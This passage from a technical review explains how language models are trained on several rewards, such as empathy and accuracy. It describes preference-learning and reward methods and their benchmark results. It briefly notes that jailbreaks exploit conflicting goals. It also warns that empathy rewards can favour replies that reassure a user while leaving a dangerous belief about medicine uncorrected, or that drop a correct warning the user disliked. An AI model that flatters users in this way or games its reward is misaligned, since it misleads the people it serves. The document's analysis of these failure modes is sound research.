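Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. In the table, the validating reply wins 60% of the time against both of the others, even though everyone prefers the candid reply to the brusque one. No single score for the validating reply fits these results, because it should then beat the brusque reply much more often than the candid one. A distribution fits if it puts the validating reply above both others with 60% probability and below both with 40%. Developers can see from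 the wide spread that something missing from the data is dividing people.

The researchers tried this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had favoured helpful and honest replies and others replies that didn't comply with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without information about which instructions each rater had followed. Many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) work by making these two goals conflict. When the researchers scored replies pessimistically, penalising those with a wide spread of scores, the reward model gave jailbroken replies the higher score much less often. In the example above, a pessimistic score would favour the candid reply, which nobody ranks last.

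But a distribution fitted to votes can't show that the 40% care ten times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that fitting a model directly to people's utilities would recover the average utility. This method requires everyone to report utilities on the same scale, and people don't even use a five-point empathy scale the same way.

### Judging under someone else's weights

Researchers who learn trade-offs from comparisons have to decide where the weights come from. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) give a set of weights to a teacher, who sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better under those weights. The learned model outputs one reward for each objective, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the weighted sums of these rewards into the probability that the teacher prefers one behaviour to the other.

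They proved that comparisons are enough to find every policy on a convex Pareto front (one without dents) if the teacher can answer for any weights. They also proved that comparisons on one objective at a time can find the policies in the dents, such as B, because they show which policies dominate others. The proofs assume that the teacher is always consistent, that a true reward exists for each objective, and that tiny changes in the weights don't change the best policy.

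Mu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmark tasks, as well as an energy-storage problem and simulated motorway driving. It performed about as well on the benchmarks as a system trained on the true rewards, and better on the other two tasks. The teacher was a program that calculated each answer from the true rewards, so the learned rewards can't have contained more information than the true ones. They may have produced better results because they were easier to train on.

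A person would probably struggle to act as the teacher in this method. Few people could say which of two replies is better if empathy counts for 0.37 and accuracy for 0.63, and the question makes sense only if empathy and accuracy are already measured in the same unit. Even if a person could answer, whoever enters the weights when the system is in use would set the trade-off, not the teacher.

### Letting people say that they can't compare

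*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) does not use weights and gives people more possible answers when they compare two options. They can say that one is better, that the two are equal, or that the two are incomparable because each is better in a different way. Most systems force a choice in such cases or discard the answer.

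In their model, each possible answer has a score, and its probability is e to the power of that score, divided by the total for all the answers. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in utility between the options. The scores are then

- first option better: (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2
- second option better: −(d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂| ÷ √2 + β

α and β control how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ controls how sensitive they are to conflict. As an illustration, we can set α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and multiply the support assistant's scores by ten to get utilities. A then beats C by 5.5 on empathy and loses by 5.0 on accuracy, and the model predicts that 90% of answers will be "incomparable". If A's accuracy score rises from 0.40 to 0.89, C's lead on accuracy shrinks to 0.1 in utility. The model then predicts that 60% of answers will favour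 A and 29% will be "incomparable", whereas dominance alone would leave the pair unranked.

Even with these extra answers, people's comparisons can't fully identify the reward for each objective. The probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and on how far apart they are. Swapping empathy and accuracy changes neither, so the answers can't show which learned reward is which. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards predict the same answers. Drago and colleagues proved that the total is always recoverable in their model but the separate objectives aren't. A team that wants an empathy reward therefore has to ask people about empathy directly.

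The proofs also assume that developers know how many objectives there are and which features of behaviour matter, and that utility is linear in those features. The fitting procedure can get stuck on a poor solution, a risk that grows with the number of "incomparable" answers. So far the only demonstration is in a small grid world.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that trains a policy directly on people's comparisons along several dimensions, without assuming that any reward function could have produced them. In a worked example, existing methods that fit rewards failed to reach the Pareto front.

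### A separate reward for each teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each teacher, rather than for each objective, using that teacher's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. It then trains a set of policies, each with different weights on the teachers, and continues to collect comparisons as the policies improve.

The experiments used simulated robots and a moon lander. In one experiment, one teacher wanted a running robot to go fast and the other wanted it to save energy. Pooling all the answers into one reward model, as standard training for chatbots does, led to almost no progress in any of the four environments. Training one policy on the average of the two learned rewards did no better. LEMUR came closest to matching a system that knew the teachers' true rewards, and it still worked reasonably well when up to 15% of the answers were wrong.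 It could learn adequate policies from 260 comparisons per teacher, although the main runs used 3,900.

LEMUR's lead over Mu and colleagues' method is less clear. LEMUR's hypervolume was much higher on a hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but the difference was within one standard deviation in the other three environments. The evaluation also used whichever policy in the set suited each teacher best, so a fast policy could satisfy one teacher and a slow policy the other. Methods that train a single policy had to satisfy both teachers with it.

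Programs acted as the teachers in all of these tests. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers each gave 200 answers in under half an hour, and the resulting policy visibly balanced bounding and crouching. The researchers present this as a proof of concept because both participants knew the method well.

LEMUR doesn't learn how much weight to give each teacher relative to the others. Instead, each person affected picks a policy from the set. That could work for a chatbot that behaves differently for each user, but a frightened person may pick the version that comforts her and doesn't challenge her belief about the medicine. Vamplew and colleagues describe an earlier agent that chooses on the user's behalf. When it detects displeasure, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches policy. An assistant built like this might withdraw a correct warning because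 the user disliked it.

If everyone has to share one policy, someone must combine the teachers' rewards. One option that Vamplew and colleagues discuss is the generalised Gini function, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight. Suppose one user cares only about empathy and another only about accuracy, and the worse-off user gets a weight of 0.7. A then scores 0.55, B 0.60 and C about 0.52, so B scores highest. At a weight of 0.6, A and B tie, so whoever picks the weight makes the trade-off. The calculation works only if the two users' rewards share a unit, and separately trained reward models don't provide one, whether they are trained for different people or for empathy and accuracy.

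### Shared meanings and different priorities

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn the weights people give to different values. They assume that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which one better serves a particular value and which one they prefer overall. The researchers use the answers about single values to train one shared reward for each value. They then infer the weights from the overall preferences.

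The algorithm sorts people into groups with similar priorities. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, updates the rewards and weights, and repeats. It also trains a policy for each group. The questions are much easier than those of Mu and colleagues, because people only have to judge by their own weights.

In a simulated fire, 15 artificial firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences, using five different sets of weights. The algorithm usually found four groups and predicted 96.8% of overall preferences on new pairs, compared with 92.2% for an adapted version of Mu and colleagues' method. In a driving task with 28 agents and three values, the algorithm predicted 90.8% and the adapted method 89.0%. The learned policies were close to the best available, but in the fire simulation fewer than half of the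 groups' policies were exactly on the true Pareto front. Results varied between runs, and two groups with different weights sometimes had the same policy.

Here the trade-off comes from people's own choices, though developers still choose the list of values, the maximum number of groups and which group's policy a new user gets. Developers can also get weights by asking people directly. Vamplew and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated a chatbot's replies and how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. PRISM is entirely in English, and its raters were online workers.

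The assumption that people share the same meaning of each value is weak for empathy. The experiments did not test it, because all the simulated agents used the same true reward for each value. Real judges in the study by Kumar and colleagues disagreed about whether the remark that everyone wishes things were different was validating or dismissive. Suppose two people care equally about empathy but disagree about that remark, so one prefers the reply that contains it and the other prefers a blunt, accurate reply. A model with a single shared empathy reward can fit their different choices only by giving them different weights, which would wrongly represent one of them as caring less about empathy.

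## How are empathy rewards built for language models?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the model writes during training, and people can't rate tens of thousands of replies in real time. Researchers therefore automate the scoring of empathy. Some have used a language model to play the user and report the user's mood, or trained a scorer on counsellors' answers. Others have measured how far each reply moves a simulated user towards satisfaction, or generated new scoring criteria for every turn of a conversation.

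### A simulated user that reports its mood

In RLVER, which Wang and colleagues developed at Tencent, the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learns to reply. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. In one group of scenarios, the user feels blameless and wants the other person to agree. The researchers prepared 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, covering eight such goals.

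After each reply, the simulator works out how this person would feel, writes down the "inner thoughts" behind that feeling, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes the user's next message to fit the new mood. The conversation stops when the user reaches the goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is

r = e_T ÷ 100

where e_T is the final emotion score. A user who ends on 80 therefore earns the model 0.80. The formula has no term for accuracy, so if the frightened user felt completely reassured and still planned to stop her medicine overnight, the model could earn the full reward.

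In some runs, the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply and received a reward of zero if it didn't. Models that replied directly tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you".

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on the Sentient Benchmark, which reports the average final emotion score. The untrained model scored 13.3. The best trained version, which wrote out its reasoning, scored 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. That version was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training with GRPO instead gave a score of 72.0. Scores on mathematics and programming tests hardly changed.

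The gain was smaller in everyday chat, where the trained model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.0 in everyday chat but 62.7 on emotional support, where the trained model scored 79.2. Some of what the model learned seems specific to the kind of conversation it was trained on.

Training with a stricter user simulator did not help. Wang and colleagues built one that accepted 33% of the model's support strategies, instead of 52%, and revealed its feelings less readily. A model trained with it scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark and 44.7 on a version with the stricter users, where the model trained with the easier simulator scored 59.6. They suggest that a model early in training rarely does well enough with a reserved user to learn what works.

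### What "verifiable" means here

The emotion scores are "verifiable" only in the sense that a researcher can rerun the simulator and inspect its reasoning. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly predicts what comforts people, each rerun will reproduce the error.

As outside evidence, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that reported strong correlations between the simulator's scores and the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. These correlations are a good reason to use the simulator to compare existing models, but a weaker reason to train on it, because optimizing for a measure can make it less reliable (Goodhart's law).

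The main benchmark uses the same simulator design as the training. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both, and the test scenarios cover the same eight goals. The score of 79.2 therefore shows only that the model learned to score well with this simulator in stories it hadn't seen.

The researchers checked for shortcuts and found that longer replies did not explain the higher scores. Scores from a language-model judge also improved on five separate skills, including insight and tailoring advice. In the best run, replies showing what the researchers call deep empathy became about eight times as frequent, while advice stayed rare. But DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the replies for this last analysis, so the analysis was no more independent than the benchmark.

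### A scorer trained on counsellors' answers

An empathy reward can also do without a simulated user. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, trained a model to answer the long posts that people in distress leave on Chinese counselling sites and forums. They collected 40,959 questions with 168,470 answers. Before answering, the model has to work through the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from a reply, and how best to respond. It learned this routine from 200 examples that a psychology professional had reviewed, and then went through GRPO with the reward

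r = r_format + r_answer

Each part is either 0 or 1. The format part is a simple text check that all four steps and an answer are present.

The answer part comes from a trained scorer. It turns the question and the answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that place related texts close together, and measures their closeness by cosine similarity (written cos below), which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. To train the scorer, Yao and colleagues took a question q, a professional counsellor's answer a⁺ and a worse answer a⁻, and used the penalty

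max(0, cos(q, a⁻) − cos(q, a⁺) + m)

This is called a triplet loss because it compares three texts. The margin m sets how much higher the good answer should score than the worse one. If the margin is 0.2, a counsellor's answer scores 0.7 and a worse answer scores 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two scores apart. The loss reaches zero once the worse answer drops to 0.5. During reinforcement learning, an answer gets a reward of 1 if its similarity to the question is above a fixed threshold.

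The bad examples strongly affect what such a scorer learns. Yao and colleagues used answers with the wrong emotion, stock sentences that appear often in the data, and answers to other people's questions. The stock sentences should help the scorer learn to give empty phrases low scores. The answers to other questions are easier to reject, because a scorer can tell advice about exams from advice about a divorce by topic alone. It may therefore reward relevance as much as empathy. A warm reply about the frightened user's medicine would probably count as relevant even if it didn't correct her.

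The threshold also gives the model little incentive to produce extreme scores, because an answer far above it earns no more than one just above it. However, the reward can't distinguish the better of two passing answers. GRPO compared four answers at a time here, and if all four earn 2, the model learns nothing from the group. If three earn 2 and one earns 1, the rescaled scores are 0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether the fourth is missing a label or is irrelevant.

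Other teams train scorers on people's ratings. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), for example, rescales ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 and trains a model to predict them. *PERM* (2026) bases its reward model on psychological accounts of empathy and evaluates a reply from several perspectives, whereas an ordinary reward model learns only general preferences.

### Paying for progress

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, score every turn by tracking what the user still needs. They build on EMPA, a benchmark with simulated users whose needs have three coordinates: cognitive empathy (x), affective empathy (y) and proactive empathy (z), which means helping the person move forward. A judge model decides how each reply changes the coordinates. When all three are zero, the user has what they came for. The distance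 still to go is

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the reward for turn t is the amount by which the reply shortened it:

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t

Suppose the frightened user starts at (2, 9, 6), a distance of 11. A good reply moves her to (2, 6, 3), a distance of 7, and earns 4. Another user starts nearly satisfied at (1, 2, 2), a distance of 3. A clumsy reply moves him to (2, 4, 4), a distance of 6, and earns −3.

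If the reward depended on absolute distance, with shorter distances scoring higher, the clumsy reply would beat the good one, 6 to 7, just because it came in an easier conversation. Rewarding the change in distance removes most of the influence of earlier turns. It also leaves the model little to gain from upsetting someone in order to comfort them afterwards, because without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happened in between. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rewarding the change worked better than rewarding absolute distance on all three benchmarks.

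GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, but two conversations that start identically differ from the first reply onwards, so their later replies can't be compared this way. Generating several continuations at every turn would fix this, but the number of conversations would grow exponentially. MICA instead runs four complete conversations per scenario and gives each reply two scores. The first compares the reply's immediate reward with the rewards of all the turns in the four conversations. The second adds up the discounted rewards from that turn to the end and compares the total with the totals at the same turn number in the other conversations. MICA then averages the two scores, so a question that only helps three turns later can still get credit.

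Training on 727 scenarios raised Qwen2.5-7B's EMPA score from 15.7 to 58.2. Training with GRPO on the same rewards, summed into one total per conversation, raised it only to 28.2, so most of the gain came from assigning credit to individual turns.

The improvement is smaller on tests other than EMPA. The same model rose from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, and from 51.5 to 54.2 on EmoBench. Larger models also gained much more on EMPA than on other tests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with three different judge models, and the 7B model's EMPA scores stayed within 2.7 points of each other, so it is unlikely that the model was exploiting one judge's quirks. However, all three judges applied EMPA's definition of empathy, so this comparison doesn't test the definition itself.

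### New criteria for every turn

Someone who has just had bad news may want comfort first and practical help half an hour later. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward should change accordingly. Their method, CARE, uses a language model to write a new rubric at each turn from the conversation so far. The rubric gives a weight to each of the same three kinds of empathy that EMPA uses, with the weights adding up to 1, and lists specific criteria under each. A second language model scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is

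r = Σ_d w_d × (average score on the criteria for d)

where d runs over cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and w_d is the weight for that turn.

In one example, a user is fed up with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The rubric weights proactive empathy at 0.45, cognitive empathy at 0.30 and affective empathy at 0.25. The reply averages 3.5 out of 5 on both proactive and cognitive empathy and 2.5 on affective empathy, for a weighted total of 3.25. In another example, a parent takes a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the rubric weights affective empathy at 0.45, cognitive at 0.30 and proactive at 0.25. With those weights, the reply about the pipe would score 3.05.

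Within any one turn, this reward is still a weighted sum, with the usual limitations. It also divides the whole reward among kinds of empathy. A criterion might cover whether the reply corrects a dangerous belief, but the formula doesn't require such a criterion.

Huang and colleagues trained the rubric writer, a version of Qwen3-8B, in two stages. For the first, they took emotional-support conversations from two existing datasets that label the supporter's strategies. They assigned each strategy to one kind of empathy, with questions as cognitive, validation as affective, and advice as proactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote a rubric for each selected turn, and two other models filtered out the poor rubrics, leaving about 1,500 examples.

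The second stage brought in people. The researchers took conversations with human users, had several language models write the next reply, and showed annotators the replies in pairs. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, which gave about 2,800 comparisons. The rubric writer then trained with GRPO on

r = r_preference + 0.1 × r_alignment + 0.3 × r_format

The preference term is higher when the rubric scores the reply people chose above the one they rejected. The alignment term checks whether the largest weight goes to the kind of empathy most common in the chosen reply. The format term checks that the rubric has the right structure.

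On 166 new pairs, the finished rubrics scored the reply people had chosen higher 59.4% of the time, scored the other reply higher 29.1% of the time, and tied on the rest. Before any training, the figures were 49.3% and 36.8%. The rubrics improved, but they still disagreed with people's choices in more than a quarter of cases, which makes them an unreliable basis for a reward. The later benchmark scores can obscure this problem.

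The human comparisons changed the priorities. After the first stage alone, cognitive empathy had the largest weight throughout the conversation. After the second, affective empathy had the largest weight until around the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. The conversations used to train the chatbot were eight turns long, so they mostly covered the period when affective empathy had the largest weight.

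Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of the rubric matter. With the full rubric, the trained chatbot scored 91.41 on the Sentient Benchmark (SentientBench). The score fell to 64.20 with equal weights for the three kinds of empathy, and to 41.62 with changing weights but six fixed criteria, so the criteria mattered more than the weights.

### How much depends on the judge

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used CARE's reward in both RLVER's and MICA's training procedures, and the figures below are for the RLVER version. The judge in this table is DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

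| Model | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.14 | 42.53 | 15.38 |
| PERM | 9.57 | 49.07 | 17.21 |
| RLVER | 46.53 | 44.23 | 26.05 |
| MICA | 78.98 | 51.47 | 52.10 |
| CARE | 91.41 | 55.88 | 95.77 |

RLVER gains over 37 points on SentientBench, which uses the simulator design it trained with, but under 2 on EQBench3, a newer version of EQ-Bench that uses role-play and transcript analysis. PERM barely changes on SentientBench but gains more than RLVER on EQBench3. These results would be hard to explain if both benchmarks measured one general skill. RLVER's SentientBench score of 46.53 is also far below the 79.2 in its original evaluation, perhaps largely because the newer comparison uses a different language model in the benchmark.

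CARE leads on all three benchmarks, and its gain on EQBench3 is respectable. Its huge gain on EMPA deserves more caution, because its reward uses EMPA's own three kinds of empathy. The size of that gain also depends on the judge. These are the EMPA scores from three judges:

| Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 28.11 | 83.54 |
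| GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

All three judges ranked CARE first, so its lead is fairly solid, but its improvement over the untrained model is about 80 points with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. A DeepSeek model also scored the replies during CARE's training, which could have raised CARE's score from the DeepSeek judge, though Gemini's high score suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. DeepSeek also scores RLVER above the untrained model, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini score it below.

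CARE improved overall on EQBench3 despite a less warm tone. GPT-5.5 scored it higher than the untrained model on insight, emotional reasoning and practical support, but lower on warmth (7.78 versus 9.65). Anyone using warmth as a proxy for empathy would have concluded that training made the model worse.

### Tests with people

Huang and colleagues asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose the best of three anonymous replies, one each from CARE, MICA and RLVER. Each person saw 30 conversations. Leaving out ties, CARE's reply won 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This supports CARE's lead, but people chose RLVER's and MICA's replies about equally often, even though the two are more than 30 points apart on SentientBench in the first table. The test showed only the next reply, which may have put MICA at a disadvantage because it is trained to make progress over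 a whole conversation.

Human evaluations also give some support to the trained scorers. In *PERM*'s user study, 68 participants preferred its replies for empathy 68.8% of the time on EQ-Bench3 scenarios and 62.5% of the time on a set of everyday emotional conversations. Human evaluators ranked replies from Yao and colleagues' model first 44.3% of the time against strong alternatives. PERM's result casts some doubt on SentientBench, where PERM scores about the same as the untrained model.

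These people were judging replies to someone else's trouble. The closest thing to a live test comes from booking assistants, which help people find a hotel or restaurant. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained one, LUSTER, with a simulated user. The user's next message counted as +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether its emotion was positive, neutral or negative. They compared each reply's result with those of alternative replies at the same point, and added a second reward for completing the booking.

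Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then used the system to complete assigned bookings. Afterwards, they rated their mood at 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.05 for the same system without the emotion training or any reinforcement learning, and 3.86 for an older emotion-aware system. Feng and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only from the older system, so the benefit of the added training is uncertain. The workers also wrote much shorter requests than the simulated user had. A distressed person might differ from a simulator in more important ways that hotel bookings can't reveal.

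In simulation, Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding emotion alone. The simulated users' average sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4% to 49.0% and the assistant left out or invented more details. With both rewards, the assistant completed 58.0% of tasks and average sentiment was 0.352. With a different language model, rewarding emotion alone increased the share of completed tasks from 47.2% to 49.8%, so the conflict between the two goals depended partly on the starting model.

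## How is a language model trained on several rewards at once?

A team with an empathy reward model and a program that checks accuracy gets two scores for every reply, but each update can move the language model in only one direction. Most teams add the scores together. The best-known alternatives date from 2023 and 2024, and newer papers mainly use them as baselines. Recent work has concentrated on setting minimum scores, choosing weights, and fixing a flaw in how GRPO handles summed rewards.

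### One training run for each weight

Weighted-sum training keeps the method of Ouyang and colleagues and replaces the single reward with a weighted total. With an empathy weight of w, the aim is to maximise

E[w × r_empathy + (1 − w) × r_accuracy] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each new value of the weight w requires another full training run. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained Llama-2 7B on pairs of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Training with five values of w took 1,477 GPU hours, or nearly 300 for each value.

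The KL penalty changes what the weight does. Without it, the weighted total selects A or C outright. With it, the best policy keeps some probability on every reply:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(total(y) ÷ β)

Suppose the support assistant starts each conversation by picking the behaviour of A, B or C, with equal chances before training, and β is 0.05. Five evenly spaced weights then give these averages:

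| Empathy weight | Average empathy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The developers trained the model five times and got about three different assistants. The penalty hardly helps B either. B's share starts at a third and is never above 19% after training, whatever the weight.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain the uneven spacing by showing that the policy moves along the Pareto front at varying speed as the weight changes. They derive this speed exactly for a model that writes one reply, with the KL penalty counted in each score. Apart from a factor between 0.71 and 1, the speed is the variance of (empathy − accuracy) among the replies the policy currently produces, divided by β. A small change in the weight therefore moves the policy a long way when it is split between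 A and C, but has little effect when it nearly always behaves like C, because the variance is then almost zero.

SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly at each one, and measures the distance between neighbouring models' scores. It adds up those distances to estimate the length of the front, picks new weights that should divide that length equally, and continues training from the existing models. In the example above, the three middle weights would move to about 0.41, 0.48 and 0.54.

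The researchers tested SURF on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that summarised Reddit posts. One reward scored the quality of the summary and the other its faithfulness to the post. With the same amount of training per weight, SURF reached a hypervolume of 4.03, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights. SURF's longest gap between neighbouring solutions was 2.9 times its shortest, compared with 5.9 times for evenly spaced weights, although SURF's ratio varied a lot between batches of prompts.

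The convergence proof covers two goals and assumes that weighted sums can reach the whole front. Equal spacing also depends on units. If the empathy scale ran from 0 to 5, equal steps along the front would mostly be equal steps in empathy.

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

*Rewarded soups* cuts the number of training runs by mixing models after training. Developers start from one fine-tuned model and train a separate copy on each reward. To get a trade-off, they average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

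θ = w × θ_empathy + (1 − w) × θ_accuracy

If a parameter is 0.2 in the empathy model and 0.6 in the accuracy model, averaging them with a weight of 0.25 on the empathy model gives 0.5. Two goals require two training runs, no matter how many trade-offs the developers try afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured the compute required at 623 GPU hours.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) presented averaging models' parameters as an efficient way to get Pareto-optimal solutions and reported consistent success on several large tasks. But a network's replies don't change in proportion to its parameters, so averaging two good models may produce a poor one. In later tests, Yang and colleagues found that weighted-sum training consistently beat the averaged models. In the Reddit test by Jiang and colleagues, averaging reached a hypervolume of only 0.75, against 3.76 for ordinary weighted sums. Jiang and colleagues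 suggest that the small model and limited training may partly explain this result.

On Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, averaging produced almost perfectly spaced solutions, but they fell short of the Pareto front. A developer who checked only that the trade-off between rewards changed smoothly would have missed this.

### Training directly on comparisons

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, so some researchers avoid it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, adjusts a language model's probabilities to fit people's comparisons. It relies on the formula for the best policy given above, which can be rearranged to show that β log(π ÷ π_ref) equals the total reward plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared.

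*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extended DPO to several goals under the name MODPO. Suppose the developers have comparisons for empathy and an existing reward for accuracy. The policy's probabilities stand for the weighted total, so subtracting accuracy's share leaves the empathy reward that the policy implies:

implied empathy = [β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) − (1 − w) × r_accuracy(y)] ÷ w

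Training uses the Bradley–Terry penalty to adjust the language model until these implied scores predict which replies people found more empathetic. In theory, this produces the same policy as weighted-sum training, without reinforcement learning.

MODPO needs comparisons for at least one goal and still trains a separate model for each weight. It also has the same limitations as a weighted sum. Dividing by w can magnify errors. At an empathy weight of 0.1, any error in the accuracy reward is multiplied by nine in the implied empathy score. Using the comparisons for whichever goal has the larger weight would limit this.

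### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

Rewards-in-Context trains one model for all trade-offs between rewards. Reward models first score every reply in an existing dataset, and the developers write those scores into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place. The language model then learns by ordinary imitation to produce the reply that goes with each prompt and set of scores. Bad replies are useful too, because the model learns from them what kinds of reply get low scores.

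Few replies in the dataset score high on every goal, so the model generates more of them in further rounds of training. The developers prompt it for replies with the top score on all goals but one and a random score on the remaining goal. The reward models score these replies, and the developers discard any reply that falls below a threshold on every goal. In the next round, the model learns to imitate the replies that are left, along with the original replies that pass the same filter.

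When the model is used, a rule turns the weights into scores to request in the prompt. With two goals, the requested score is the maximum for a goal with a weight of at least 0.5, and only part of the way up the range for a goal with a smaller weight. An empathy weight of 0.3 gives a requested score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest empathy score in the data. If versions A to D supplied the data, the prompt would specify an empathy score of 0.66 and an accuracy score of 0.90, a combination that none of them achieves. The model can only extrapolate, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will fall short on empathy rather than accuracy.

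Yang and colleagues' costs for two goals and five weights were as follows.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum training | One per weight | 1,477 |
| Rewarded soups | One per reward | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, imitation only | One | 54 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two further rounds | One | 153 |

Rewards-in-Context also produced a better front than the other two methods for helpfulness against harmlessness and for humour against helpfulness. Its lead was clearest on Reddit summaries. The model's summaries were already faithful to the posts before fine-tuning, which made them more popular but less faithful. The two reinforcement-learning methods started from the fine-tuned model and couldn't fully recover the lost faithfulness.

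Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the trade-off, and Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores. A subtler problem is that someone has to supply the numbers. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means, and note that users seldom express their wishes as weights.

### Floors and the price of missing them

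Constrained training maximises one reward subject to floors on the others. Suppose the developers want as much empathy as possible with an average accuracy of at least 0.60. The usual technique is to maximise

empathy + λ × (accuracy − 0.60)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It works as a price on accuracy. While the policy misses the floor, the algorithm keeps raising λ, so each missing point of accuracy costs more. Once accuracy is above the floor, λ falls again, though never below zero.

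When the multiplier λ is zero, A has the highest total but misses the floor by 0.20, so λ rises. A's total is 0.90 − 0.20λ, C's is 0.35 + 0.30λ, and B's is always 0.60. A and C tie at 0.68 when λ reaches 1.1. Just above that value, the policy switches to C, which exceeds the floor by 0.30, so λ falls and the policy switches back to A. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* lists this kind of oscillation and weak enforcement of the floors as common failings of such methods.

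B doesn't win at any value of λ, even though a floor of 0.60 selected B when the developers were choosing among finished versions. Using λ to enforce the floor turns it back into a weighted sum whose weight the algorithm adjusts. (A λ of 1.1 corresponds to an empathy weight of 1 ÷ 2.1, or 0.476, which is where A and C tied before.) If the policy uses A 60% of the time and C 40%, average accuracy is exactly 0.60, which meets the floor even though most users get A. A KL penalty smooths the jumps by letting the policy mix its behaviours, but the floor still applies to the average rather than to each conversation.

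MOPO, a method from Agnihotri and colleagues, sets floors directly on people's comparisons. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's reply to a typical alternative on the main goal, and each floor is a minimum for that probability on another goal. A floor of 0.55 on empathy would require the model's replies to win at least 55% of empathy comparisons. This is an advantage for a value with no natural unit, although the floor still depends on which alternatives people see and who does the judging.

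Estimates from a limited number of comparisons can be too optimistic, so MOPO applies the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate. The practical version periodically resets each floor to a set fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. Developers then don't have to search for workable values, but the floor can drop with each reset. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that starts at 0.60 and only just meets each new floor could fall to 0.54 and then 0.49, so a team with a safety requirement would want a fixed floor instead.

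### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a chatbot, so Agnihotri and colleagues first used an artificial problem where they could calculate it. The policy sees a number x between 0 and 1 and chooses another, y. In one version, the rewards are

r₁ = eˣ + √y − y  and  r₂ = −sin x − y²

The policy controls only y. The first reward is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0, so the whole trade-off lies between those values. If a floor lets the second reward fall by at most 0.01, the best choice is y = 0.1, which keeps 86% of the possible gain on the first.

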